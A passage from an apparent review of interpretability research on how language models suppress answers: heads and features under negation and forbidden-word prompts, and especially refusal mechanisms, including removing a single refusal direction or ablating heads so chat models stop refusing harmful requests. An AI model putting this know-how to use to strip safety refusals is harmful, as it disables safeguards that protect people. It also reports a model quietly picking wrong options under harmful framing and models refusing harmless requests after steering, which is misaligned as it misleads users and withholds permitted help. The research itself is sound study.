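The five heads don't all suppress the original answer in the same way. On the plain question, head 31.13 supports the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". When the model successfully changed its answer, negation reduced this attention from 36.3% to 8.6%. The original answer became less likely because the head supported it less, not necessarily because the head wrote anything against it. Removing such a head would not release a brake, because the head was already contributing less.

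The direct output of head 25.8, by contrast, supports several answers of the right kind, with or without negation. But removing the head raised the log-probability of the original answer by 1.47 nats and lowered that of the new answer by 0.49 nats, so by the ablation test it is a brake on the original answer. It may act through later components.

A shared signal controls many of these changes. The researchers derived a single direction by averaging the difference between the negated and plain questions at the last position. Subtracting it at layer 24 while Gemma 3-12B answered 612 negated factual questions shifted the gap by 32.3%. When they also held the selected heads and neurons at their normal values for the negated questions, the shift fell to 9.2%, so these components account for about 70% of the direction's effect. But the direction explains only about a third of the gap, so much of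 the negation's influence must affect the answer in other ways.

This form of suppression often fails. Eight models each repeated between 37 and 71% of their correct answers to the plain question when it was negated. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When Gemma 3-12B failed, head 31.13 still reduced its attention to the answer words, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

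However, reducing retrieval further did little to correct the failures. Among 606 repeated answers, removing what five heads read from those words left 94.9% unchanged. The researchers chose these heads by how much their attention dropped, so the group only partly overlaps with the first five. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons left 58.6% unchanged. Those neurons tend to promote the same favourite answers whatever answer the model has to avoid. If a favourite is the answer to avoid, promoting it makes the error more likely.

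The Gemma experiments complicate the idea of construction because they suggest a stock of favoured replacements, whereas Zhou and colleagues found outputs that fit the negated concept. The difference may come from the tasks, since "not an amphibian" includes the property to exclude, but with "not the capital of Spain" the model has to work out which city to avoid.

### Does the forbidden concept remain active?

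In psychology, the "white bear" effect is the tendency for people to think more about something after being told not to. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* tests for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention white bear." The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal vectors whether a concept is present. They compared the probes' scores, from 0 to 1, on prompts that forbid a concept, request it or leave it out.

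At the last position in layer 3, the average score was 0.67 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.39 when the prompt left it out. This difference shrank in later layers. When the researchers averaged over all positions instead, concepts remained detectable through most of the model. In layer 1, the score was 0.79 for forbidden concepts, 0.76 for requested ones and 0.16 for absent ones.

The average over positions is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes the words that name the forbidden concept. The researchers therefore tried prompts that describe the forbidden concept without naming it, for example as a large white mammal in arctic regions, and the scores were again well above those for absent concepts. Recognition of the name cannot explain these scores, but a description also conveys the concept. Overall, a forbidden concept is easier to detect than an absent one and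 usually harder to detect than a requested one. These results do not show the stronger psychological effect, in which forbidding a concept makes it more active than mentioning it would.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, looked for forbidden concepts in a model's activations while it did an unrelated task. They asked 25 models to copy a neutral sentence exactly. In the same prompt, they told the model to think about a concept such as bread, told it not to, or gave no such instruction. For each concept, they subtracted the average vector for unrelated words from the vector for "Tell me about [concept]" to get a direction. They then measured how far the residual stream pointed along this direction at each copied word.

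Telling a model to think about bread raised this measurement, but in most models, telling it not to left the measurement at or below its level with no instruction. Any remaining trace of the concept was strongest at punctuation and words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the model needs little of the vector to copy these tokens, which leaves more room for other information.

The two results are compatible because they cover different moments. The probes detect the concept most clearly while the model processes the prohibition, and the copying experiment measures how much of the concept remains while the model writes about something else. A return to the normal level doesn't prove that a brake was acting. The model may have counteracted a concept that the prompt had activated, or it may never have activated the concept while copying.

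### Attention to forbidden words

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that heads attended slightly less, on average, to a concept's tokens when the prompt forbade the concept than when it asked for it. If some heads monitored the forbidden word, they might attend to it more, but the average shows no such increase. The reported difference is −0.002, although the two averages given for it, 0.001 and 0.012, imply a larger drop of 0.011.

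The clearest exception was head 4 in layer 14, whose share of attention on the concept's tokens was 0.068 higher when the prompt prohibited the concept than when it requested it (95% interval 0.061 to 0.076). The researchers interpret this as a sign that a few specialised heads, rather than the whole model, handle suppression.

A different comparison gives less support for this interpretation. The researchers also told the model not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers, and measured attention to tokens associated with the original concept. Forbidding the concept itself raised average attention by only 0.0009 relative to this control, well within chance variation (p = 0.55). The test appears to use only seven paired values, so it could easily miss a real effect, and it doesn't rule out an effect in individual heads. Still, much of the change may come from being given any prohibition,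 whatever concept it forbids.

Even a head that responds specifically to the forbidden concept may not suppress it. In GPT-2 small, heads that promote "Mary" and heads that oppose it all attend to the same name. Head 14.4 could be suppressing the forbidden concept, promoting it or passing information to other heads. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in this head's layer mattered most for negation in Llama-3.1-8B, but they switched off attention across groups of layers and did not test the head by itself. Ablating it would help show whether it is a brake.

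### A map of heads that raise and lower the forbidden word

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, used prompts that name a topic, forbid one word and then add up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. They disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and recorded how the forbidden word's score changed. They classified 29.7% of the heads as suppressing the word, 26.7% as amplifying it and 43.7% as neutral.

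Suppression was more common in layers 0 to 7, while the middle layers contained both strong suppressors and strong amplifiers of the forbidden word. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers around layers 12 to 17. Most heads had very small effects, but a few changed the word's score by up to 4 logits. Mann and colleagues attribute at least 80% of the "rebound", the rise in the forbidden word's probability, to 15 to 20 heads.

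The map gives better evidence about individual heads than attention does, but it has important gaps. Mann and colleagues do not report a matched random control for the group of 15 to 20 heads. The percentages of suppressing and amplifying heads also depend on the minimum effect size counted, and heads with tiny effects could be classed as either by chance. If the 80% comes from adding up the effects of single heads, it may not match the effect of disabling the whole group.

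Mann and colleagues measured "rebound" by comparing the forbidden word's probability after each amount of distracting text with its average probability after the longest distractions. This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it, because a word can be more likely soon after it appears, whether the prompt forbids or requests it. Some of the amplifying heads may therefore be ordinary copying heads that respond to a recent word. Running the same ablations on prompts that request the word would distinguish heads that respond to the prohibition from heads that respond to the mention.

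## Is refusal carried by particular heads or by a direction that many components write?

The brakes described so far mostly lower the score of one word or label, whereas refusal suppresses a whole class of answers. A chat model that declines to explain how to build a weapon, for example, withholds everything it might have written on the subject. Refusal has become the main test case for a brake in the residual stream. Researchers can make several chat models refuse or stop refusing by moving the stream along one direction, but searches for the heads behind refusal have given mixed results.

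Refusal heads and refusal-suppressing heads are both brakes, so their effects are easy to confuse. Refusal heads hold back answers by making refusal more likely, so removing them should lead to more answers. Removing refusal-suppressing heads, which hold back refusal, should lead to more refusals.

Measuring refusal is also harder than measuring the suppression of "Mary" or "California", since no single token stands for it. One solution is to compare two typical first words:

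refusal margin = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

This margin covers only the start of the reply. Other researchers read the whole reply, or train a classifier on the model's internal vectors instead of reading the reply. Part of the disagreement about heads comes from these different ways of measuring refusal.

### Six heads in Llama-2

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso used the refusal margin in *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object, such as a bomb or a pie, then patched values from the harmful requests into runs on the harmless ones.

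Copying the early residual stream at the object's position had a large effect, as expected, because it swaps the pie for the bomb. More surprisingly, copying the stream at a formatting token after the request also had a strong effect in layers 5 to 15. When Arditi and Obeso did this in layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie but still described the request as one about pies. The model therefore carried a signal about harm separately from its record of the task.

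Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Six heads passed the threshold that Arditi and Obeso set for individual effects. When they copied only the outputs of these six, the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. When they also doubled those outputs, it refused outright. In preliminary tests with other prompt templates, they found four refusal heads common to all of them.

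The model still strongly refused harmful requests when Arditi and Obeso ablated the six heads or replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless request. They concluded that the heads are sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it. The claim of sufficiency needs some qualification, since an explicit refusal required doubling the heads' normal output.

A simple threshold would produce this pattern. In an example with invented numbers, a harmful request moves the stream 10 units along some direction, the six heads supply 3 of those units, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 5. Copying the heads into a harmless run adds 3 units, which is too few to cause refusal, but doubling them adds 6, which is enough. Removing them from a harmful run leaves 7 units, so the model still refuses.

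Arditi and Obeso also averaged the vectors that the six heads write on harmful requests, relative to harmless ones, and found that the vectors were similar across heads. Subtracting this average from the residual stream did suppress refusal. Subtraction can lower the total along the direction by any chosen amount, whereas ablating the heads removes only what they wrote.

### One direction in place of a circuit

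Arditi, Obeso and several colleagues kept searching for a refusal circuit with different kinds of patching. They found its rough outline but learned little from it. They later suggested this was unsurprising, because models acquire refusal during fine-tuning, which seems to adjust existing circuits more than it builds new ones.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues then searched for a direction instead of components. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), they compared the average residual stream at the end of harmful instructions with the average at the end of harmless ones. This gave one candidate direction per layer, and they kept the one that affected refusal most on a separate set of harmful instructions.

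Arditi and colleagues tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. When they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. They then added it at one layer, at its average strength on harmful instructions, while the models answered 128 harmless ones. This made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, called it unethical to list five books about machine learning. They report the same pattern in open-source chat models from several families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

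Two features of the design make the result more convincing. The researchers chose the direction only for its effect on harmful instructions, so the selection can't explain the refusals of harmless ones. They also scored each reply to a harmful instruction twice, by searching it for common refusal phrases and by classifying it with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The second score helps avoid mistaking a damaged model's gibberish for an answer.

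The experiment shows that refusal depends on how far the residual stream points along this direction. Like any test of a direction, it doesn't show how many components write to it. Arditi and colleagues did not know how the models compute the direction from the text of a request, or how later components turn it into a refusal.

They also made no claim about what the direction represents, which could be refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in more than whether the model refuses them. At the end of the instruction, the main axis of variation in the stream separates the two sets, and beyond a certain layer this axis coincides with the difference between their averages. The contrast between the two sets is therefore close to one-dimensional, but it could reflect harmfulness rather than refusal.

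Earlier studies that Arditi and colleagues cite suggest that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. In Vicuna 13B, harmfulness directions still classified requests accurately after changes to the wording had made the model refuse less often. Other researchers found that a system prompt can make refusal more or less likely by moving the residual stream along a different direction from the one that separates harmful from harmless requests.

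### Redundancy across layers

A 2026 layer-by-layer replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that no single layer's direction is necessary. The direction from layer 12 had the strongest effect by itself, but removing every layer's own direction reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests by about the same amount whether or not layer 12 was included.

This is weaker evidence that many components write the direction than it first appears. Leaving out one layer changes the intervention very little, because the residual stream carries whatever layer 12 writes on to layer 13, where the next subtraction can remove most of it. The test shows that researchers can intervene on the signal at many depths, which would also be true if a few heads wrote it early. It covers only one model, and it identified refusals by matching phrases, which sometimes misclassified compliant answers as refusals.

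In the same replication, a refusal score based on logits diverged from the written replies. Removing the layer-12 direction at every layer lowered the score to −3.67, while removing a separate direction for each layer lowered it only to −0.98. The replies hardly differed, because both scores were already low enough for the model to answer.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single component that gave clean control over refusal. In the Qwen models Kwon examined, no single direction did either, although a classifier using the whole internal vector could often tell whether the model would refuse. In SmolLM2-1.7B, however, one direction was enough. The number of directions needed to control refusal may therefore vary between models, and is separate from the number of components that write each direction.

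### Heads that suppress refusal

Other researchers have found small groups of heads with large effects on refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a classifier on 256 examples to predict from the model's last-layer vector whether it would refuse, and it was right more than 95% of the time on held-out examples. The classifier's output, between 0 and 1, is the refusal score.

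In several models with weak safety training, this score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop a refusal cliff. Models with stronger safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff. During the reasoning, the models with weak safety training scored about as high as the others, so they had apparently recognised the harm and then lost the tendency to refuse.

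The tokens at the cliff are a fixed template that marks the end of the reasoning. The same template follows harmless requests without causing a drop, so Yin and colleagues suspected heads that bring in information from earlier in the text. They scored each head by passing its output alone through the classifier. This is direct logit attribution, but with the classifier's vector instead of the difference between two tokens' vectors. Most heads contributed little, but a few in the deeper layers, which they call Refusal Suppression Heads, pushed strongly against refusal.

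They then set the outputs of these heads to zero. Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, and ablating 3% brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Before ablation, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 32.0% and 31.2% of requests in one standard test. It is unclear whether the percentages of heads ablated refer to all heads or only to those already identified as suppressive. If they refer to all heads, 3% of the larger distilled model's 1,024 heads is about thirty, which is about as many components as Wang and colleagues found suppressing a forbidden word in Llama-2.

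The fall in harmful answers is valuable evidence because it was measured in the text the models wrote. But Yin and colleagues describe no comparison with removing random heads. They also limited this test to 1% and 3% of heads because removing more could make the text incoherent, which would also reduce harmful answers. The rise in the refusal score is not fully independent evidence, because they used the same classifier to select the heads. Removing a head that lowers the score will usually raise the score, unless later components compensate.

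Some of the suppression depends on the reasoning. When Yin and colleagues cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer at once, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often. The heads therefore seem to carry something from the reasoning that favours compliance, but the ablations don't show what it is.

### Heads that support refusal

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, also found that reasoning can weaken refusal, but they looked for heads with the opposite role. Qwen3-4B, whose reasoning can be turned on or off, gave harmful answers to 22.94% of requests in one test set with reasoning on and 15.39% with it off. When reasoning is off, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would have been.

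Yan and colleagues looked for heads whose strongest attention moves to this empty space when reasoning is off. Head 16 in layer 10, for example, attends mostly to the word "assistant" when reasoning is on and to the empty space when it is off. The heads that showed this shift most often were in the lower layers. Yan and colleagues interpret the shift as a way for the model to rely less on reasoning that would justify an answer.

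The researchers ablated the chosen heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads in each layer. At the empty space, the refusal signal fell further when they ablated the chosen heads than when they ablated the random ones. This test is less circular than the one for the refusal cliff, because the researchers picked heads by where they attend, not by what they contribute to the signal.

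Yan and colleagues describe the result as a fall in refusal rates, but they calculated the rate from the model's internal vectors and did not count refusals in its replies. They projected the vectors onto the difference between refused and fulfilled requests, and counted how many test cases exceeded a threshold. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these heads strengthen an internal signal for refusal, but it does not show whether the model can refuse without them.

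Another result suggests that the heads are only part of the mechanism. After Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, the refusal signal at the empty space fell by 44% in the layers after the 22nd, from 0.336 to 0.188, but the most frequent attention shifts became only 0.8% less common. Either the heads attended to the same place but wrote something different, or the drop came from other components, such as the MLP neurons that Yan and colleagues also linked to safety.

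### Knowledge, safety and the pattern in Gemma

Models also refuse when they lack information. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether these refusals use the same internal signal as safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matched topics. Each set has a question the model can't answer because it concerns something fictional or unknown, a request it should decline for safety or privacy reasons, and an acceptable version of each. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with and without extra training in both kinds of refusal.

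For each kind, Son and colleagues took the average difference between the refused prompts and their acceptable versions. At the layer where the two directions agreed best, the cosine of the angle between them was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. They then split each direction into a shared part, along the line midway between the two, and a remainder specific to one kind. For two directions of length one whose cosine is c, the lengths of these parts are

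shared part = √((1 + c) / 2)

specific part = √((1 − c) / 2)

The shared part therefore has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the specific part has a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths are calculated from the cosine, so they are not further evidence of overlap.

A second test showed that the overlap is asymmetric. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first represents the decision to refuse, then the specific reason in later layers.

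To find the heads that write these directions, they scored each head by how much further its output points along each direction on refused prompts than on acceptable ones. Most heads scored close to zero for both kinds of refusal. Most of the few high-scoring heads wrote towards both directions, although some wrote mainly towards one.

In Llama and Qwen, the five heads that contributed most to the shared direction were in the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma, they were spread between 12% and 60% of the model's depth. Son and colleagues describe Gemma's pattern as more distributed, which is true across layers. But the heads' positions don't show whether Gemma needs more heads than the other models to produce the signal. To determine that, we would need to know what share of the whole projection the top five heads supply in each model.

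Ablating the five heads lowered the residual stream's projection on the shared direction more than ablating random heads did, in all three models with extra training. Copying the five heads' outputs into acceptable prompts raised the projection more than copying random heads' outputs did. As with the refusal cliff, the way the heads were selected nearly guarantees both results, but the ablation shows that other components did not fully make up for the loss.

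When Son and colleagues removed ten heads in Gemma that write the part specific to knowledge refusals, the projection onto that part rose on safety prompts instead of falling. The heads may do something different on those prompts, or other components may respond to their removal. Late MLP layers also contributed to the specific part in all three models, though less in Gemma.

Son and colleagues counted actual refusals when they added the directions to the stream, but not when they removed heads. Adding either direction made Llama refuse many more acceptable prompts, with a moderate increase in Qwen and a small one in Gemma. Gemma's refusals may therefore depend on signals that these directions don't capture, in which case the list of heads that write the directions would be incomplete.

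### Do the measurements explain the disagreement?

The studies changed different things and recorded different outcomes:

| Work | Intervention | What the researchers measured | Result | Comparison with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal mechanisms* | Removing six refusal heads | Written replies | Refusal continues | None described |
| Arditi and colleagues | Removing or adding one direction | Written replies | Refusal falls or rises | Not applicable |
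| Yin and colleagues | Removing refusal-suppressing heads | Classifier score and harmful replies | Score rises, harmful replies fall | None described |
| Yan and colleagues | Removing refusal heads | Classifier score | Score falls | Chosen heads have more effect |
| Son and colleagues | Removing five heads that write the shared direction | Projection on that direction | Projection falls | Chosen heads have more effect |

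No head study in the table both compares its heads with randomly chosen ones and measures the effect on the model's replies. Yan and colleagues, and Son and colleagues, showed that the heads they studied matter more than others to an internal signal. Arditi and Obeso, and Yin and colleagues, looked at replies but did not rule out that other heads would have given the same result.

The evidence for refusal heads is therefore compatible with the finding that removing them doesn't stop refusal. A signal can drop by a third and still be strong enough for the model to refuse, as 7 units were in the invented example. The two results would conflict only if removing the same heads had little effect on the signal in one study and a large effect in another.

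Measures based on replies can also disagree. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that derived a refusal direction from multiple-choice questions. The direction changed how a model answered such questions but did not stop it from refusing in free-form replies.

The heads also differ in role and position. Yin and colleagues found heads in deep layers that work against refusal at the end of a chain of thought. The heads in Llama-2 and Qwen3-4B support refusal from lower layers, and the shared heads in Son and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models support it from the last layers. A single model could contain all three kinds. Early heads may help produce the refusal signal, late heads may pass it on, and others may oppose it once the model has reasoned towards an answer.

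The evidence is stronger for the direction than for any of the groups of heads, because shifting the residual stream along it can increase or decrease refusals in the replies of many models. Researchers don't yet know how many heads write the direction. To find out, they would have to remove larger and larger groups of the components that write it and count the refusals in the replies.

### Refusal features that redirect attention

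To suppress an answer, the direction also has to change what later components do. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one way this happens in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The model did not openly refuse, but often gave the wrong option.

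Goel and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The model no longer recognises which option is correct.
- Attention heads still select the correct option, and a later component, such as the last MLP layer, reverses the choice.
- Refusal features stop the heads from attending to the correct option.

A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that a separate network has learned to identify, usually with a recognisable meaning. One feature marks correct answers. Even with the harmful statement, it was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, so loss of knowledge can't explain most of the errors.

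If the second explanation were right, the answer-selecting heads would still attend to the correct option. In many cases they attended more to the wrong one, so the choice had changed before any later component could reverse it.

To test the third explanation, Goel and colleagues broke the heads' attention scores down into pairs of features. Suppose the stream at the current position is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the stream at an earlier position is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score between them is

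score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ Q) · (gⱼ K)

where Q and K are again the head's query and key matrices. Each pair of features raises or lowers the score separately. When the model answers normally, a feature for "an answer is needed" at the current position combines with the correct-answer feature at the right option and raises its score.

Under the harmful statement, this pair was still active, but another pair opposed it. A feature at the current position, which Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", interacted with features for harmful content at the options and lowered the attention score. In ordinary conversations, this feature is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. In a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with the harmful-content features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. It had almost no interaction with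 the correct-answer feature, so the attention score was lowered because the model had marked the content as harmful, not because the answer was correct.

Reducing this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Goel and colleagues got the same result when they reduced it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, which links the effect to attention and makes a separate route unlikely. Their results support the third explanation, but they call the work preliminary and don't describe a comparison with reducing an unrelated feature.

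This brake works like the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small, which suppress a name by changing where other heads attend. It is concentrated in one feature at the heads' queries, but that feature may have many sources. Changing the harm features was less effective. Weakening the main harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required changes in more layers and in earlier ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model's assessment of harm may build up over many layers before it reaches the refusal feature.

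Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms and the model advised them to see a doctor, and when users asked for a fake invoice and it offered a template for a genuine one. The base model, before any training as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have created the behaviour or brought it out, but they don't know whether it built the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

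## Do brakes sit in MLP layers instead of attention heads?

Some well-documented brakes sit in MLP layers. In other cases, researchers have found suppression in both attention heads and MLP layers, or couldn't trace it to any single component. MLP layers are the obvious place to look when no head seems to suppress a behaviour, because they are the only other components, apart from the embedding, that write to the residual stream.

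### How a neuron or a feature suppresses an answer

If neuron n in an MLP layer has the output vector vₙ and the activation aₙ, its direct effect on the margin between two answers is

direct effect = aₙ (vₙ · w) / ρ

where w and ρ are the same as in direct logit attribution. The neuron works against the answer when aₙ and vₙ · w have opposite signs. Since it can't read other positions, it usually depends on heads to bring it information about earlier words.

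A neuron can also act as a brake on one answer by promoting another as the default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron raises the log-odds of "No" over "Yes" by 2 nats on every question, and that the evidence for "Yes" never lowers them by more than 1.5 nats. The model will answer "No" until something lowers the neuron's activation.

Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, many researchers study features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

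x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's strength, which is zero for almost all features on any one input. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder feature therefore belongs to a particular MLP layer, whereas a feature from an autoencoder trained on the residual stream may come from heads, MLP layers or both.

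*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) described two types of neuron that restrain the model's predictions. Suppression neurons, at the very end of the network, lower the scores of some tokens and so sharpen or recalibrate the prediction. Entropy neurons have large output vectors but almost no direct effect on any particular logit. They act through the final normalisation. A large vector that favours no token still increases ρ, which shrinks every difference between logits. If ρ grows by a quarter, for example, a margin of 2 nats falls to 1.6. An entropy neuron can therefore make the model less confident in its most likely answer without favouring another.

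*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small by their large weights and even effect across the vocabulary. Direct logit attribution misses these neurons if it holds ρ fixed, because their direct contribution to any margin is close to zero. Their role varies. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* noted cases where raising such a neuron's activation made the model more certain.

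### Letter counts that appear early and lose out late

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied how models complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". It tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly.

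The models nevertheless carried information about the correct count. Linear probes predicted the count from the internal vector at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost between these two positions.

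To see where the correct answer loses out, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each component in the later layers. They measured the gap between the probability of the answer the model gave and that of the correct one. Three groups of components widened this gap, by the following average amounts in percentage points:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
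| Second-to-last MLP layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last MLP layer | 8 | 7.5 |

In Llama, the last MLP layer accounts for almost all of the suppression. In Qwen, the heads in the last layer contribute 9 of the 21 points, more than either MLP layer. The brake on the same task can therefore appear to sit in an MLP layer in one model and in a mix of heads and MLP layers in another.

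These figures don't establish suppression by themselves, because a last layer that only promoted "1" would also widen the gap. Datta and colleagues also measured the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong. On these prompts, the wrong answer has the highest probability at the output by definition, so the gap must open at some layer. A stronger test would be to remove the last MLP layer and check whether the correct count returns.

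Datta and colleagues used activation patching to swap the outputs of individual attention heads between prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both. No head stood out as the one that carries the count to the end of the prompt. Recoveries of less than 5% appeared in many layers, which suggests that many heads each pass on part of the information.

In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the clean output of head 32.4 moved the margin away from the correct count, with a recovery of about −10 to −15%, so by this test the head is a brake. Datta and colleagues place it in the final layer and treat it as support for the 9 points they attribute to heads there. But Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so if the label is right, the head is a few layers before the last and isn't part of those 9 points.

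The size of the head's effect is also uncertain. Datta and colleagues weighted each recovery by its absolute size when averaging, which favours extreme values. A head with a recovery of −0.30 in one case and zero in nine others has an ordinary average of −0.03, but a weighted average of −0.30. They also patched only pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer on the clean prompt, whereas the figures in the table come from prompts the model got wrong.

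*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) includes the missing removal test for a related task, counting repeated tokens. In all three models, one MLP layer at 85 to 93% of the network's depth writes the wrong count. Setting this layer's output to zero in one model changed some wrong answers from 8 to 16 and left others unchanged, but never restored the correct count. In another case, removing the layer moved the output towards the correct count at every length tested. A layer can therefore write a wrong answer without being the only thing preventing the right one.

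MLP layers can also make an answer less likely by promoting other answers. In the negation experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that MLP layers from about 17 to 25 turn the signal from attention into specific alternatives. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows".

### A default "No" and the features that release it

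*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a brake in MLP layers through several steps. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model reported a detection in about 39% of trials. Without an injection, it always answered that it detected nothing.

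The researchers compared attention with the MLP layers before looking for smaller units. For each of the 50 heads with the highest attribution scores, they trained classifiers to tell detected concepts from undetected ones, using the residual stream before and after the head added its output. Adding the head's output changed accuracy by only −0.1% on average. Replacing the output of an entire attention layer with its average from runs without an injection also had little effect on detection. Doing the same to the MLP in layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer.

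Next, the researchers used transcoders to split the MLP outputs into features, and selected the 200 "gate features" whose direct contributions most favoured "No" over "Yes". The strongest, feature 9959 in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to tokens just before an emphatic "no". Its activation is highest without injection and falls as the injected vector gets stronger in either direction.

The gates give way through a chain of three steps:

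1. The injected concept activates features that the researchers call evidence carriers. These are concentrated in the layers soon after the injection, with a peak at layer 38, and each responds to changes in a particular direction.
2. The carriers write vectors that point against the ones the gates respond to, which lowers the gates' activation.
3. As the gates become less active, "No" loses support and the model can report a detection.

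The gates are therefore a brake on reporting an injection, and the carriers release this brake by inhibiting the gates.

Ablations on the top gate support the second step. For six concepts, the researchers removed all the evidence carriers during injection, and the gate's activation roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Removing features only weakly linked to the gate left its activation near the starting level. Removing the carriers raised the activation both for trees, which the model detected in 97% of trials, and for monuments, which it never detected. Before the removal, the gate was less inhibited for concepts the model rarely detected, so some failures may occur because the carriers don't inhibit it enough. But the gate's activation correlates only weakly with detection (r = −0.23).

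The result of ablating the gates themselves is easy to misread. In this study, ablating a gate means resetting it to its level without an injection:

change in the MLP output = (level without injection − current level) × d

where d is the gate's output direction. Since the injection has lowered the gate, resetting it raises it again. The ablation therefore restores the brake instead of removing it. When the researchers reset up to 200 gates, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also ran the opposite test, in which they gave the gates their injected levels on prompts without an injection. This released the brake, and the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

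Both results come from groups of gates, not from the top gate alone. Resetting up to 200 gates eliminated about three quarters of the detections, while replacing the whole output of the layer-45 MLP eliminated about 38%. The brake is therefore concentrated in a few late layers but spread over many features. The release is even more distributed, with hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the highest-scoring ones reduced detection only modestly.

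These experiments are better evidence for MLP layers than most, because the researchers made the same replacement in attention and MLP layers. But they don't rule out attention. A transcoder describes only MLP layers, so the search for gates could not have found an attention head. The researchers think attention layers collectively help carry the injected signal, but they leave the details open.

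The gates seem to have developed during post-training, since the top gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model. Its response remained when the researchers removed the refusal direction, but removing that direction still raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. So the gates are probably not the only brake on such reports.

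### A feature that depends on the autoencoder

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for a feature that withholds answers to sensitive survey questions. They asked 26 models about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and compared the replies with real survey results. When a model refused a sensitive question, they used its logits for the allowed answers to work out what it would have said. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average, these withheld answers scored 0.718 and freely given answers scored 0.690. They call this the alignment veto, in which safety training stops a model from expressing an answer it has formed.

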